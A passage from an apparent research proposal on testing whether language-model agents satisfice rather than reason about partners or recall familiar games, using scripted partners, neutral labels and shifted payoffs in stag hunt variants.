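The closest published check for win-stay, lose-shift comes from a negotiation game. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that pairs of language models changed how they divided resources after 84.3 percent of rounds with a poor result. They repeated their division after 51.5 percent of rounds in which they hadn't claimed more than was available. These groups of rounds can overlap, because claims could fit within the limit even when a better division existed, so the two figures don't cleanly separate reactions to failure from reactions to success. The models also talked to each other and could have changed their plans because of what they heard.

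Other researchers have hidden the payoffs. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) withholds the description of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model has to learn the game by trial and error. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), agents see everyone's actions but only their own noisy payoffs. Each agent keeps a list of possible payoff tables and a list of possible strategies for the others, and updates their probabilities after every round. It then draws one table and one strategy according to those probabilities and plays a best reply. Best-reply learners can use this method when they don't have a payoff table, but a satisficer wouldn't need the lists.

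Researchers can also make a familiar game harder to recognise by changing its labels, payoffs or story. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the actions in its stag hunt F and J, and *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) uses colours in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) combines neutral labels with unusual payoffs such as 4.2 and 8.9. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) presents the game as a work task in which two agents choose between "query" and "local". Its payoffs form a stag hunt in which querying, the equivalent of stag, is the better choice only if the partner is more than 90 percent likely to query.

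### A test for satisficing

A test could combine these methods with a scripted partner, so that the researcher controls what each agent experiences. The agent would play Game B with neutral labels, which the researcher swaps between trials. It would know the payoff table and see the partner's past actions. Three changes to this game would distinguish satisficing from reasoning about the partner and from recalling a familiar game.

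In the first case, the agent and its partner both start on hare, and after some rounds the partner switches to stag and stays there. The agent's payoff from hare is still 3, so a satisficer that aspires to 3 has no reason to react. An agent that reasons about its partner should switch to stag once it is more than 75 percent confident that the partner will keep playing stag.

The second change alters the payoffs but not the partner's behavior. One group of agents plays the first 20 rounds with 1 point added to every payoff, and another group plays them with 1 point subtracted. The partner always hunts hare, and the researcher tells the agents that it will continue to do so. All agents then learn that the payoffs have returned to normal. Hare now earns everyone 3 points, but the first group is used to 4 and the second to 2. If the agents' aspirations follow their earnings, the first group should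 then try stag more often than the second. An agent that plays best replies should hunt hare in both groups, because the differences between its payoffs never changed.

Adding a constant to every payoff is a better test for an aspiration level than multiplying the payoffs, which *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) does in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Multiplying also changes how much an agent loses by making a mistake, so an agent that makes fewer mistakes when it has more to lose would change its behaviour even without an aspiration level.

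The third change tests whether agents are recalling the usual game. It restores the hunting story but lowers the payoff for a shared stag to 2.5, so hunting hare is better whatever the partner does. An agent that sees the new payoffs and still hunts stag is probably repeating what it has learned about the usual game.

| Change to Game B | Satisficer | Agent that reasons about its partner | Agent that recalls the usual answer |
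|---|---|---|---|
| The partner moves from hare to stag | Stays with hare | Switches to stag | Does not react |
| Hare falls from 4 to 3 for one group and rises from 2 to 3 for the other | Tries stag more often after the fall | Hunts hare in both groups | Behaves the same in both groups |
| The hunting story returns, but a shared stag pays 2.5 | Settles on hare if it aspires to 3 | Hunts hare | Hunts stag |

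The researcher could also state an aspiration level, for example by telling agents that 3.5 points per round is good enough. That would show whether a model can follow a satisficing rule, but the test also needs agents that receive no target, to show whether the model satisfices without being asked.

A second version should hide the payoff table and the partner's actions, so that each agent sees only its own payoffs. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) similarly compares agents in routing games that see only their own past actions with agents that also see the actions of others. If agents satisfice only when the payoff table and the partner's actions are hidden, satisficing would be a fallback rather than their normal way of choosing.

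The models' own explanations would be useful but can't establish whether an agent switched actions because of its payoff or its partner. El Mir and colleagues found that the stated intention contradicted the chosen action in only 0.2 percent of cases, but an agent could still react to a bad payoff and then justify the switch by referring to its partner.

The number of games matters more than the number of rounds, because rounds in the same game depend on one another. A researcher would need about 90 independent games in each group to distinguish a switching rate of 50 percent from one of 70 percent. El Mir and colleagues had 20 per condition. Even a long game would cover only a tiny part of the time scales in the theorems, so it is more practical to estimate from short games how often a model switches after each size of disappointment. Researchers could then use those estimates in simulations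 to predict where pairs of such agents end up in Games A, B and C.
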